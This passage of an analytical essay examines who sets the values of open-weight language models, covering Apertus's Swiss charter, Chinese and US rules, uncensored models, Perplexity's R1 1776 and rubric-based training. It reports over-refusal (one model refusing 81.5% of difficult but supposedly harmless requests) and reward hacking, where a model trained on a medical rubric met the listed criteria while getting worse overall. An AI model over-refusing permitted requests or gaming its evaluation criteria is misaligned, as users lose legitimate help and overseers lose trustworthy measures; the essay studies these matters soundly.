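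Only the smaller of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, went through this stage before release. The team skipped it for the larger model, which got worse at mathematics in early trials. After the release, they traced the problem to mismatched settings for splitting text into tokens. With that fixed, the stage improved the larger model's charter score by 2.4%. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the smaller model's download page, describes the charter as the principles that "govern the responses of the models". This overstates the charter's role in the larger model as released, since that version did not go through this stage.

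But the larger model's charter score had already risen by 21.3 points in the previous stage, and the smaller model's by 22.5. That stage rewarded answers that a Qwen model judged good on general qualities, chiefly helpfulness. So most of the reported gain in following the charter came from training that didn't mention it. Perhaps the charter score mostly measures the general quality of answers, in which case it is weak evidence of how well the models follow the charter's distinctively Swiss clauses.

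The same report shows how hard it is to follow every clause of a charter. After alignment, the smaller model refused 81.5% of a set of difficult but supposedly harmless requests, up from 3.6% before reinforcement learning and alignment. Xu and colleagues point out that some of these requests deserve a refusal, but the refusal rate is still hard to reconcile with a charter that warns against paternalism.

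The team also had to balance the charter against other goals. The model followed the charter better when it criticised its own answers instead of relying on Qwen, winning 73.2% of comparisons, compared with 67.4% with Qwen. But it also did about 3% worse on mathematics, so the team chose Qwen. Swiss residents may well want the same, but no one had asked them.

A national charter is also harder to justify for an open model because people in other countries use the model too. Schlag counted more than 2.7 million downloads of Apertus by May 2026, and its developers trained it on text in over 1,000 languages. A fair Swiss procedure could give Swiss residents a reason to accept the result, but it gives none to a user in Nairobi. Similarly, the American participants in Anthropic's exercise could not speak for Claude's users abroad.

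### Writing disagreement into the charter

Beltoft and colleagues would have their charter mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, to avoid overstating agreement. A contested provision would contain the main version and one or more minority versions of equal standing, with a note of who supports each and why. A disagreement would qualify only if it survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to a recognisable group rather than a few individuals. An underdetermined provision would leave the matter to whoever deploys the model.

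A charter of this kind might make a secular reply to the grieving user the default and record a religious reply as an alternative. A hospital chaplaincy could then switch to the religious reply without breaking the charter. Recording minority positions would also show whether the same group loses every time. But a charter with many contested provisions gives developers little guidance.

Citizens would suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of developers and citizens would decide. Beltoft and colleagues used a simulation of 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half developers and half citizens drawn by lot, to test whether hostile participants could take over the process. When hostile citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, the process reliably withstood them until they made up more than 55% of the population. When they only flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement,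 it withstood them up to 80% of the population.

Much of this robustness comes from assuming that all the developers are honest. When at least three-quarters of citizens were hostile, the charter had almost no harmful provisions if developers held 75% of the seats, but almost all its provisions were harmful if developers held a quarter or none. The safest committee in the simulation is the one that gives citizens the least power, as Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge. The simulation also gives every provision a fixed label of harmful or not, whereas real disputes over a charter are often about whether something is harmful.

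The workload result may be more useful in practice. Even with no hostile citizens, the committee ended with an average backlog of 465 items, and only 77% of the good proposals reached the charter.

### China's rules

A state can also set the standard by law. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures for generative AI services, which took effect that August. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. They must also prevent content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image, undermines national unity, discriminates or promotes violence. The government's stated aims are to encourage the healthy development of the technology, protect national security and the public interest, and safeguard citizens' rights.

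The agencies had published a draft and invited comments, and the final version was milder in several respects. So China can also claim to have held a consultation. But by Gabriel's standard, its procedure lacks any way for people who reject the ruling party's values to contest them on equal terms.

The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply directly to someone who runs downloaded weights in Brazil. But Chinese companies often release the weights of models that they also offer at home, and the behaviour can come with the download. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collects questions on politically sensitive topics that DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 refused and other models answered. Since anyone can run R1 without DeepSeek's website, a filter on the site can't account for all of its refusals.

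Counting refusals can miss much of the effect. In 2024 the developer Leonard Lin tested Alibaba's Qwen 2 and found that it refused sensitive questions far less often in Chinese than in English, but its Chinese answers tended to follow the Chinese government's position more closely.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre is part of a government that competes with China over AI, and it ran the tests because a presidential plan called for them. Its finding is consistent with independent ones, but the exact ratio depends on which narratives it tested.

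These tests don't establish which stage of training is responsible. A model might learn the government's line from Chinese web text that censors had already cleaned, from the company's own filtering, from example answers or from preference training. The Chinese technical guidance of 2024 gives companies reasons to act at several of these stages. It tells them to reject sources of training text in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, and to check that the finished model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Naseh and colleagues suspect design choices during training or alignment, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have not released the data that would settle it. (Others have retrained such models to remove the behaviour, which shows that it can be changed afterwards but not where it came from.)

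This uncertainty matters for Apertus too. If its Qwen judge treats one account of Taiwan's status as neutral, it could give higher scores to answers that match that account while appearing to apply the charter.

### The American order on neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that limits which language models US federal agencies may buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and acknowledging uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order argues that ideological aims make answers less accurate, and cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. It also says that the government should hesitate to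 regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice truth to ideology.

The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogmas it forbids but gives no comparable example from the political right. This weakens its claim to neutrality, since a standard acceptable to people of all parties would also have to apply to the government's allies.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to carry out the order. Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts for language models, and they had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies mainly on documents from vendors, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and on a way for users to report bad answers. It doesn't set a single test that a neutral model must pass.

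The order is much narrower than China's measures because American companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else. It could still affect the public if vendors find it cheaper to train one model for all their customers. The neutrality rule also bans only deliberate encoding, so it doesn't cover a political slant that a model can pick up from its original training text without anyone intending it.

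## Deployers and users should choose for themselves

A national charter applies one standard to everyone it covers. Many supporters of open models would rather let each community or company choose its own standard.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued at the United Nations in June 2026 that deployers and users should choose their models' standards for themselves (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He argued that no assistant can be unbiased, so if a handful of American and Chinese companies make all of them, everyone gets those companies' biases. People need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. Most countries can't afford to build a leading model, but they could adapt an open one to their own languages and values. Vaughan-Nichols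 (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed.

LeCun helped start Project Tapestry, which is meant to produce such a model. Each partner would train on its own text and share only the resulting parameters, so no country would have to hand over its archives. Anyone could then adapt the combined model. The project held its first workshop in May 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will work.

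The comparison with newspapers is a good argument against monopoly, but readers choose their newspaper, while customers who use a bank's chatbot get the one the bank chose. Open weights give the choice first to the deployer, meaning whoever puts the model into use. Users can choose only if the deployer offers them settings or they run a model themselves.

### Uncensored models

In 2023 many open models had learned from answers written by OpenAI's ChatGPT. In *Uncensored Models*, the developer Eric Hartford complained that these models had also picked up OpenAI's standard, which he described as broadly American and progressive. He released versions of several models that refused fewer requests. He wrote that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each have their own model, because "every demographic and interest group deserves their model".

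Hartford also argued that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. He thought people expect to control what they own, so a model on someone's own computer should do what its owner wants, as a toaster does. He accepted that a popular public chatbot should resist answering dangerous questions, and he held users responsible for what they do with a model's output.

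Nous Research describes its Hermes models as aligned to the user and says the end user controls how they behave.

But a model trained to do whatever it is told still learns a standard, obedience to the user, and may also keep values from its base model. A reader commenting on Hartford's essay asked how he could recognise a biased answer, and whether he would only be replacing one bias with his own. The essay has no answer beyond letting people choose.

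Reboot's *AI Alignment Is Censorship* reaches a similar position from a different political direction. It argues that all alignment is control over content, and that the word "alignment" hides how much power this gives the companies. In its example, a parent asks for advice about a queer child and gets a lecture about harmful content because a government has pressured the developer. "Censorship" is a poor description of some alignment training, such as teaching a model to write shorter summaries. The worry about political pressure is more persuasive, since people who like a company's standard today may not like the one that replaces it.

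Hartford also argued that communities need a model without any alignment to build on. The formula for the reward gap from the first section shows what he may have had in mind. Suppose a developer has trained a model so that it mentions prayer to bereaved users only 0.1% of the time, and a hospital chaplaincy wants 50%. With $\lambda = 1$,

$$\text{reward gap} = \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} - \ln\frac{0.001}{0.999} = 6.9$$

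A gap that large requires 99.9% of the chaplaincy's raters to prefer the religious reply. If the model had started at 10%, the gap would be 2.2 and 90% of raters would be enough. Earlier training therefore makes a different standard harder to reach, but the chaplaincy can compensate by lowering the penalty. At $\lambda = 0.1$, two-thirds of its raters would be enough even if the model started at 0.1%, though the rest of the model's behaviour would then be freer to drift. Starting from an unaligned model is convenient, but communities can manage without one.

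### What a deployer can change

The easiest change is to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The chaplaincy could tell the model to ask about a mourner's faith before it mentions prayer. This also works with closed models, within limits the company sets. But the model may not follow the instructions, and Maiya and colleagues found that training on a charter changed a model's character more reliably.

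A deployer can also supply a policy to a second model that checks the first one's work. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models for this, called gpt-oss-safeguard. The deployer gives the checker a written policy and a piece of text, such as a user's message or a draft reply. The checker returns a verdict on whether the text breaks the policy, along with its reasoning. The deployer's software can then act on the verdict, for instance by blocking the reply or requesting a new one.

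The chaplaincy's policy might forbid any promise of a reunion after death unless the user has already expressed that belief. If this proved too strict, the staff could rewrite a sentence and use the new policy at once. With a conventional filter, they would have to label new examples and retrain it. OpenAI cautions that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate on complex risks, and that the checker's reasoning takes time and computing power. The checker also can't teach the assistant to console people better.

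Further training changes the assistant itself, and for this the deployer needs the weights or a company that offers training as a service.

| Change | Data | Money | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None, apart from some test conversations | Almost nothing extra | Clear writing |
| Supplied policy | A written policy and some labelled test cases | The cost of running a second model | Policy writing and ordinary programming |
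| Further training of a small model | Thousands of examples or preference pairs | Perhaps hundreds of dollars for computing, more for new data | Machine-learning experience |
| Further training of a very large model | Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts for R1 1776 | More than most academic groups can afford | A specialist team |

For a small model, computing often costs less than collecting the judgements used in training. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, four hours of preference training on Zephyr's 16 processors would cost $128. But Tunstall and colleagues already had GPT-4's judgements from UltraFeedback, and an organisation whose values those judgements didn't reflect would have to collect its own.

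### R1 1776

R1 1776 is the best-documented case of a deployer replacing a developer's standard. Perplexity, an American company with an AI search service, wanted to use DeepSeek's R1 but not its answers on Chinese politics, so it retrained the model and released its own version in February 2025. According to eWeek, the company said it could not use R1's reasoning without first addressing the model's bias and censorship. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the commercial example of an investor who might ask how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price.

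Perplexity's experts listed about 300 censored topics. The company built a classifier to find questions on these topics among prompts that users had agreed to share. It collected about 40,000 prompts in several languages this way and used them to retrain the model.

Perplexity's download page for *R1 1776* describes a test with more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects. Human and AI judges assessed how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity also reports that the retrained model matched R1 on mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", but a test for evasion can't establish that, because a model could pass by answering every question frankly but wrongly.

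China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports tests of the free version of R1 1776 on Perplexity's service in March 2025. In English, the model handled most of the disputed topics with more nuance than before, but its answers in Chinese had hardly changed. They still described Taiwan as part of China "since ancient times" and praised the government's record on human rights in Xinjiang.

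Part of the explanation may be quantisation, which deployers often use to make a model cheaper to run by storing its parameters less precisely. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared two copies of a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The quantised copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the unquantised copy refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to them that the company had evaluated the unquantised model but served the quantised one to customers. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April, after China Media Project's tests.

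A forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers a guess at how compression could undo retraining. If retraining moves a parameter from 0.500 to 0.503, a compressed format that stores only steps of 0.01 rounds both values to 0.50, and the change disappears. A change to 0.507 would survive as 0.51. If retraining consists mostly of very small changes, compression can erase much of it. The post adds that DeepSeek originally trained R1 at low precision, so compression might bring back some of the original behaviour. That reasoning fits the full-sized model better than the copy Rager and colleagues tested, which is built on Meta's Llama.

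The relapse matters to other deployers because people share compressed copies of the model, and Perplexity's download page lists 12. Anyone who adopts one for its political openness would have to test that copy, since the results for the original may not apply.

Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 questions from their collection of questions censored by R1, described in the previous section, to R1 1776 in English. It refused none. For 600 of the questions, they compared its answers with those they had managed to get from the original R1, using two OpenAI models as judges. One judge rated the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. One judge flagged two errors in an R1 1776 answer that called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08.

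Naseh and colleagues also measured bias by asking which model's answers were closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini. The original R1's were closer in about 70% of cases. This shows little about neutrality unless o3-mini is neutral on China, which they only assumed. The accuracy result is more worrying, though it would be stronger if people who know Chinese history had checked the answers. Perplexity did stop the refusals, at least in the uncompressed model, but it is doubtful that its customers got more accurate answers.

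### How many people change the defaults

Perplexity is a well-funded company with a commercial reason to retrain R1. Others used the model without retraining it. Nvidia offered R1 to businesses through a service that cost $4,500 a year per processor. China Media Project found no sign of retraining in the trial version, which repeated the Chinese government's line on Taiwan and Xinjiang. In its product information, Nvidia called trustworthy AI a "shared responsibility" and left it to developers to adapt the model. If those developers assume that Nvidia has already adapted it, nobody chooses a standard and DeepSeek's stays in place.

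There is no good count of how many deployers retrain open models. Companies seldom publish the versions they make for their own use, and a download may come from a person, an automatic system or a company fetching the same file again. The available figures suggest that many more people use open models than adapt them. Perplexity's page shows 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in a month and 11 fine-tuned versions built on it. It also lists R1 1776 as one of 285 fine-tuned versions of R1. Many such versions probably teach a model a task or a subject without changing its values.

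People seem to adapt small models most because they are easier to run and retrain, although larger ones usually answer difficult questions better. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that the Qwen model with the most derivatives in its series has only half a billion parameters.

Many deployers also seem to accept the defaults. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Qwen is now the most downloaded model family in the world, and that Airbnb's chief executive praised it for being fast, cheap and good enough. Some organisations told the newsletter that they couldn't use Chinese models, but their reasons were branding and compliance. The title of ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* makes the same point.

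LeCun's argument can still hold despite this. Most people never start a newspaper, yet they still benefit from having several to choose from. Similarly, a few active groups could adapt models for everyone else. But people would have to know how the versions differ, and they can't learn that from a page where a model is described as unbiased.

### Who bears the harm

The case for letting owners choose is weakest when a model harms someone else. A person who receives a scam message, for example, had no say in which model wrote it. Governments require drivers to hold licences and insurance because cars injure other people, so Hartford's comparison of a model to a car, a lighter and a knife supports ownership with conditions.

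How much the objection matters depends on what the deployer changes. If a chaplaincy makes its model more religious, the change mainly affects people who use the chaplaincy's service, most of whom can go elsewhere. If a fraudster's model stops refusing to write scams, the victims can't opt out. Hartford's novelist is closer to the chaplaincy, since a fictional murder has no real victim. A developer who releases a model's weights can't allow changes like the chaplaincy's while preventing the fraudster's, because people with moderate skill can remove the model's refusals.

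One reply is that refusals were never much protection against determined criminals. AI as Normal Technology's *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argues that training on human feedback protects everyday users well from accidents, such as a chatbot that becomes abusive without being asked, but is unlikely to stop people who intend harm. On this view, misuse is a matter for the law and for safeguards at the point of use. Fraud is a crime even when a model wrote the message. Email services can filter scams, banks can delay suspicious payments, and regulators can hold a company responsible for the assistant it offers to the public.

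This is a good reply for scams, where the harm requires several further steps and other people can intervene. It also puts responsibility on someone who knows how the model will be used, which the original developer often doesn't know. But refusals probably stop some people who lack skill or patience, and punishment comes too late if the harm is very large.

LeCun told the United Nations that the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons were "very widely overstated", and likened restrictions on AI to 15th-century restrictions on the printing press. He offered no evidence about what current models can do, and the models' growing skill at hacking makes the comparison harder to defend. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a disagreement between two theories of danger. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg fear that a few companies will control AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei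 fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them, and a company can't monitor or recall weights once people have downloaded them.

Someone could accept both fears and still want deployers to decide how a model talks about prayer, Taiwan or taxes. Under this approach, developers would release the weights of weaker models, which can do only limited damage whoever uses them, and offer the strongest and most dangerous ones only through a service they can monitor for misuse. Deployers would have full control over the released models but would have to follow the developer's rules when using the others.

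## Correctness and role standards should replace preferences

The views so far differ on whether companies, raters, publics or deployers should have their preferences about a model's answers count. Another view is that preferences are the wrong target, whoever holds them. A football referee isn't supposed to make the call that most of the crowd wants. Similarly, a model should be correct where someone can check its answer, and elsewhere it should do what its role requires.

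### What a preference leaves out

Tan, Carroll and colleagues make the philosophical case for replacing preferences in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). A preference ranks two options but doesn't record the reason. One rater may prefer the religious reply to the grieving user because it is warmer, and another because they believe it is true. The reward model gets the same label from both raters, although they might disagree about a warm secular reply. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values such as honesty and kindness. A model that learns only the rankings may therefore guess wrongly about new cases.

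A single reward also assumes that people can compare any two options. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may think that neither option is better, but also not think that the two are equally good.

The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent this. Suppose a mourner can't rank a secular and a religious reply, and picks each half the time. The formula gives the two replies equal rewards. Someone then improves the wording of the secular reply, and the mourner prefers the new version to the old one 73% of the time, so the formula gives the new version a reward 1 higher than the old one. It then predicts that the mourner will also prefer the new version to the religious reply 73% of the time. But if the choice was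 hard because the replies offer different kinds of comfort, better wording may not make it easier.

Preferences also change as people learn, reflect and adapt their wishes to what they can get, sometimes under oppression or addiction. An assistant that satisfies someone's current preferences may therefore be shaping their later ones. Tan and colleagues still accept using rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

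### Assumptions from economics and control theory

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces some of these problems to the fields that preference training took its tools from. The idea that one number can represent how much a person wants something came from economics. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this is possible if a person's preferences meet certain conditions. For example, the person must be able to compare any two options, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert judges that essentially none of the conditions hold for the preferences used to train language models.

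The methods for maximising a reward came partly from control theory, where engineers developed them for problems with a clear measure of success, such as using as little energy as possible. A reward model is fitted to raters' choices and has no such measure, and Lambert and colleagues cite studies in which reward models matched people's choices only about 60% to 75% of the time. Developers who maximise a reward model's score don't get the guarantees that these methods offer in control theory. They also tend to presume that the model contains only the preferences they collected, although it starts as a language model that already has biases.

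None of this proves that preference training fails. A formula can be a useful approximation even if its assumptions are false, and people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. Lambert and colleagues don't propose abandoning preferences, but they want developers to test reward models directly, document who supplied the data, and tell users which preferences a model is meant to reflect.

### The good assistant

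Tan and colleagues go further and propose a different target. An AI system should meet the standards of its role, so a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road and a general assistant should be a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant would:

- not presume to know what the user values
- help with a hard choice without pretending that one option is best
- respect the user's values, which may take priority over an immediate request
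- let those values change without manipulating them
- respect other people, and refuse to harm them directly.

An assistant that met this standard would look for signs of the grieving user's faith, or ask what would help, before mentioning prayer. This standard is more specific than "helpful, honest and harmless".

Tan and colleagues argue that raters already apply role standards. InstructGPT's raters judged whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves. OpenAssistant told its volunteers to disregard their personal beliefs. On this account, ratings are evidence about a standard, and developers are wrong to describe their work as matching human preferences.

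The difference between what users prefer and what a model should do matters when a majority wants something it may not be entitled to. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. Their answers don't settle whether the model should write them. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

Tan and colleagues want the people affected by each system to negotiate its standards, and they expect people to agree more easily on general requirements than on how to rank every possible outcome. If negotiation fails, developers could follow the norms that people would hypothetically accept. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could run its own, which is close to LeCun's position. For systems that harm outsiders, they hope the parties would at least agree on minimal safety standards.

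When agreement on standards is only hypothetical, whoever imagines it gets to decide what people would agree to. Real agreement needs institutions that mostly don't exist yet, and Tan and colleagues concede that we had better "make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them".

### What a correct answer settles

Developers have put more effort into correctness than into negotiating standards. Many open reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, learned largely from verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks. Whether 91 is a prime number doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so nobody has to decide who should choose the right answer to questions like this.

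The developer still chooses the questions. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI rewarded its open-weight model for solving mathematics and science problems, logic puzzles such as Sudoku, and programming tasks with automated tests. The company also used programs to check whether answers followed instructions about length and style.

For mathematics, science and logic, Moonshot kept only problems of moderate difficulty, because its training method works only when the model gets some answers right and others wrong. The model answers a problem several times, and the method compares each answer's reward with the average. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight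 are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Training therefore improves the skills that the developer included, through problems that the model sometimes solves.

A check covers only part of an answer, such as the opening letters in the goldfish poem. The developer must also decide which forms of an answer to accept, since a program that checks for "0.5" may reject "one half".

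The formula from the first section shows what happens to everything the program doesn't check. Suppose a model answers a homework question correctly but tersely 30% of the time, correctly with an explanation 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. With $\lambda = 0.2$, every correct answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148:

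| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and terse | 30% | 74% |
| Correct with an explanation | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong | 60% | 1% |

Terse answers are still three times as common as explained ones, because in this ideal case a verifiable reward preserves the starting model's mix of styles among its correct answers. If a company's example answers taught the model to be terse, the model will still reflect that preference after training with this reward.

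Much of what people ask has no checkable answer. Moonshot's website, Kimi, gives writing a research report as an example, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives medical advice. Even some of the tasks that Moonshot lists under verifiable rewards rely on judgement. One model judges whether the text provided supports factual claims, and another judges whether a hostile prompt has got past the safety rules. Staff wrote the first safety prompts about risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and whether an answer about fraud is unsafe can't be checked the way a maths answer can.

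### Kimi K2's rubrics

For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge uses to score an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that rubrics draw on expert knowledge, cover many aspects of quality, list common errors, and give important criteria more weight. A judge should also be able to assess each criterion separately.

Moonshot had Kimi K2 judge its own answers in pairs, using several sets of criteria. The report prints five:

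- **Clarity and relevance.** The answer should be brief and address what the user wants. If the user expects a choice, it should offer one definite answer.
- **Conversational fluency and engagement.** It should sound natural, suit the tone of the conversation and use follow-up questions judiciously.
- **Objective and grounded interaction.** It should avoid flattery and comments about the user's question.
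- **Initial praise.** It must not open with a compliment such as "Good question!".
- **Explicit justification.** It must not explain why it is a good answer.

Moonshot describes the first three as its assistant's "fundamental values" and uses the last two to stop the model from gaming the judge. Together, the five form a role standard, but mostly one about manners. None mentions factual accuracy, which Moonshot addressed elsewhere in training.

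Moonshot acknowledges that its rules, which favour decisive answers and penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong", may have made the model sound too certain. The five printed criteria don't expressly forbid such phrases, so they evidently aren't the whole standard.

Tan and colleagues want an assistant that admits what it doesn't know and doesn't pretend to know which of two hard options is better, while Moonshot rewards one that gives a single definite answer. Both are describing a good general assistant, so the role alone doesn't determine which standard to use.

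Preferences also re-enter training through the judge. Moonshot first taught K2 to judge using a mix of open and in-house preference data, and it lets the model weigh most of the criteria against its own "internal priors". Moonshot keeps updating the judge on tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics, hoping that better judgement will carry over to subjective tasks. This may help the judge notice bad reasoning, but it doesn't determine how brief an answer should be.

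### When a model learns the rubric too well

A rubric can also mislead by omission. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a panel of three leading models compared a model's answers to medical questions before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model had learned to meet the listed criteria, which can make unlisted qualities such as precision, relevance and conciseness worse.

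*Rubric Dropout* found a similar pattern over time. A stronger judge's scores rose, peaked and then fell, while the scores from the judge used in training kept improving. As a remedy, the paper proposes changing the rubric reward during training so that the model can't exploit it with a fixed template.

The medical result complicates the case for replacing preferences with rubrics, because the researchers detected the failure by asking judges which answer was better overall, and that is a preference. If the rubric and the overall judgement conflict, someone has to decide which to trust.

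### A constitution in 329 parts

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a far more detailed rubric. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 divide the constitution for the Claude models into specific behaviours, then refined these over several rounds. The final rubric has 329 items, each with a definition, a scale and a passage from the constitution. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback are separate items, as are arguments for the left and for the right, so a developer can change the weight of one without changing the other.

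Gaebler and colleagues used 89 of the items to train three open-weight models: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each model scored candidate answers on the items. It also read the full constitution and ranked the same answers by how well they followed it. The researchers then calculated the item weights that best predicted these rankings. An answer's reward is the weighted sum of its item scores.

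These weights revealed a problem that would not have been visible in a conventional reward model. The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so the reward favoured it. Qwen's weight was near zero and gpt-oss's was negative. When the researchers penalised sycophancy, the trained models' ratings of a poem or an argument depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

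Rubrics also kept some bias out of the trained models. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured stereotypical jobs for men and women. Models trained with conventional reward models learned the bias and also showed it in film recommendations. Models trained with the rubric changed little, because its item on discrimination records whether a model treats people differently but not which sex benefits.

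In another experiment, they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. All three models became more conservative, even on political topics left out of training, and the opposite change made them more liberal. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful. The two adjustments had largely independent effects, though raising the helpfulness weight also made some models more liberal.

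This is good evidence that developers can aim a rubric at particular behaviours, but weaker evidence that the control would hold under heavy optimisation, because Gaebler and colleagues chose the highest-scoring answers from a fixed set and trained the models to imitate them. The models therefore had little opportunity to do what the medical model did and find new ways to exploit the rubric.

### Who writes the rubric

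The political experiment also shows how much of the choice lies with researchers. With the same constitution and the same 89 items, they produced more liberal or more conservative models depending on a number they set. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that neither a constitution nor preference data resolves whose values a model should reflect.

In the grief example, a single rubric point can change how often the model gives religious replies. Suppose a rubric rewards replies that acknowledge the loss and suggest someone to talk to, and the secular and religious replies do both equally well. The model starts with 10% religious replies, and $\lambda = 1$. If the rubric's author adds a point for mentioning prayer, the share rises to 23%, and if the author deducts a point, it falls to 4%. If the author leaves prayer out, the share stays at the 10% set by whoever shaped the starting model. An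 author who agrees with Tan and colleagues might instead reward asking the mourner what would help. Many people would accept that, but a chaplain could object that someone in grief shouldn't have to answer questions first.

A rubric does make such choices easier to find. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a research survey, notes that explicit criteria make a reward easier to audit, though it can mislead if an important requirement is missing. Gaebler and colleagues released their items, rankings, weights and trained versions, so a small project could keep the rubric and set its own weights without hiring new raters, but it would still be using Anthropic's list of what matters, as Claude interpreted it.

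Tan and colleagues could reply that they want the people affected to negotiate the standard, not a rubric's author to set it. But those people would have to negotiate the weights as well as the principles, and the Swiss survey did not settle the weights. General requirements may be easier to agree on partly because they leave the weighting to someone else.

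## How much does the choice of feedback signal change behaviour?

All the views described so far assume that a different signal would produce a noticeably different assistant. If a model trained on volunteers' rankings behaved just like one trained on GPT-4's scores, there would be little reason to argue about who supplies the feedback. The best test is to change the signal while keeping the starting model and training method fixed. Few researchers have done this, since each comparison requires training several models. Their results suggest that the signal has a large effect on some behaviours and very little on others.

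### Honesty and kindness in eight models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, trained eight models, one for every combination of two starting models, two datasets and two algorithms. The starting models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The datasets were UltraFeedback, which records GPT-4's judgements, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which records crowdworkers' choices. The algorithms were DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needs a reward model. Each model learned to imitate the chosen answers in its dataset before preference training.

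The researchers expected UltraFeedback to favour honesty and HH-RLHF to favour kindness. They tested this by giving the models small social dilemmas. In one, somebody bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model receives the expert's real opinion as a rating from one to five stars, then picks what the expert would say from eight phrases: four adjectives such as "good" and "amazing", each with and without "not".

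They then used a mathematical model of polite speech, which psychologists had developed for people, to turn these choices into weights. In its simplest form, the value of a phrase to the speaker is

$$\phi \,\ln P(\text{listener infers the true rating}) \;+\; (1-\phi)\,(\text{average rating the listener infers})$$

A speaker with $\phi = 1$ cares only about informing the listener, and one with $\phi = 0$ only about making them feel good. Suppose the cake deserves one star. In this invented example, "terrible" gives the listener an 80% chance of inferring that and an average impression of 1.2 stars. "Not amazing" gives 25% and 2.3 stars, and "good" gives 2% and 4 stars. The values are then:

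| $\phi$ | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.28 | −1.54 |
| 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 2.42 |

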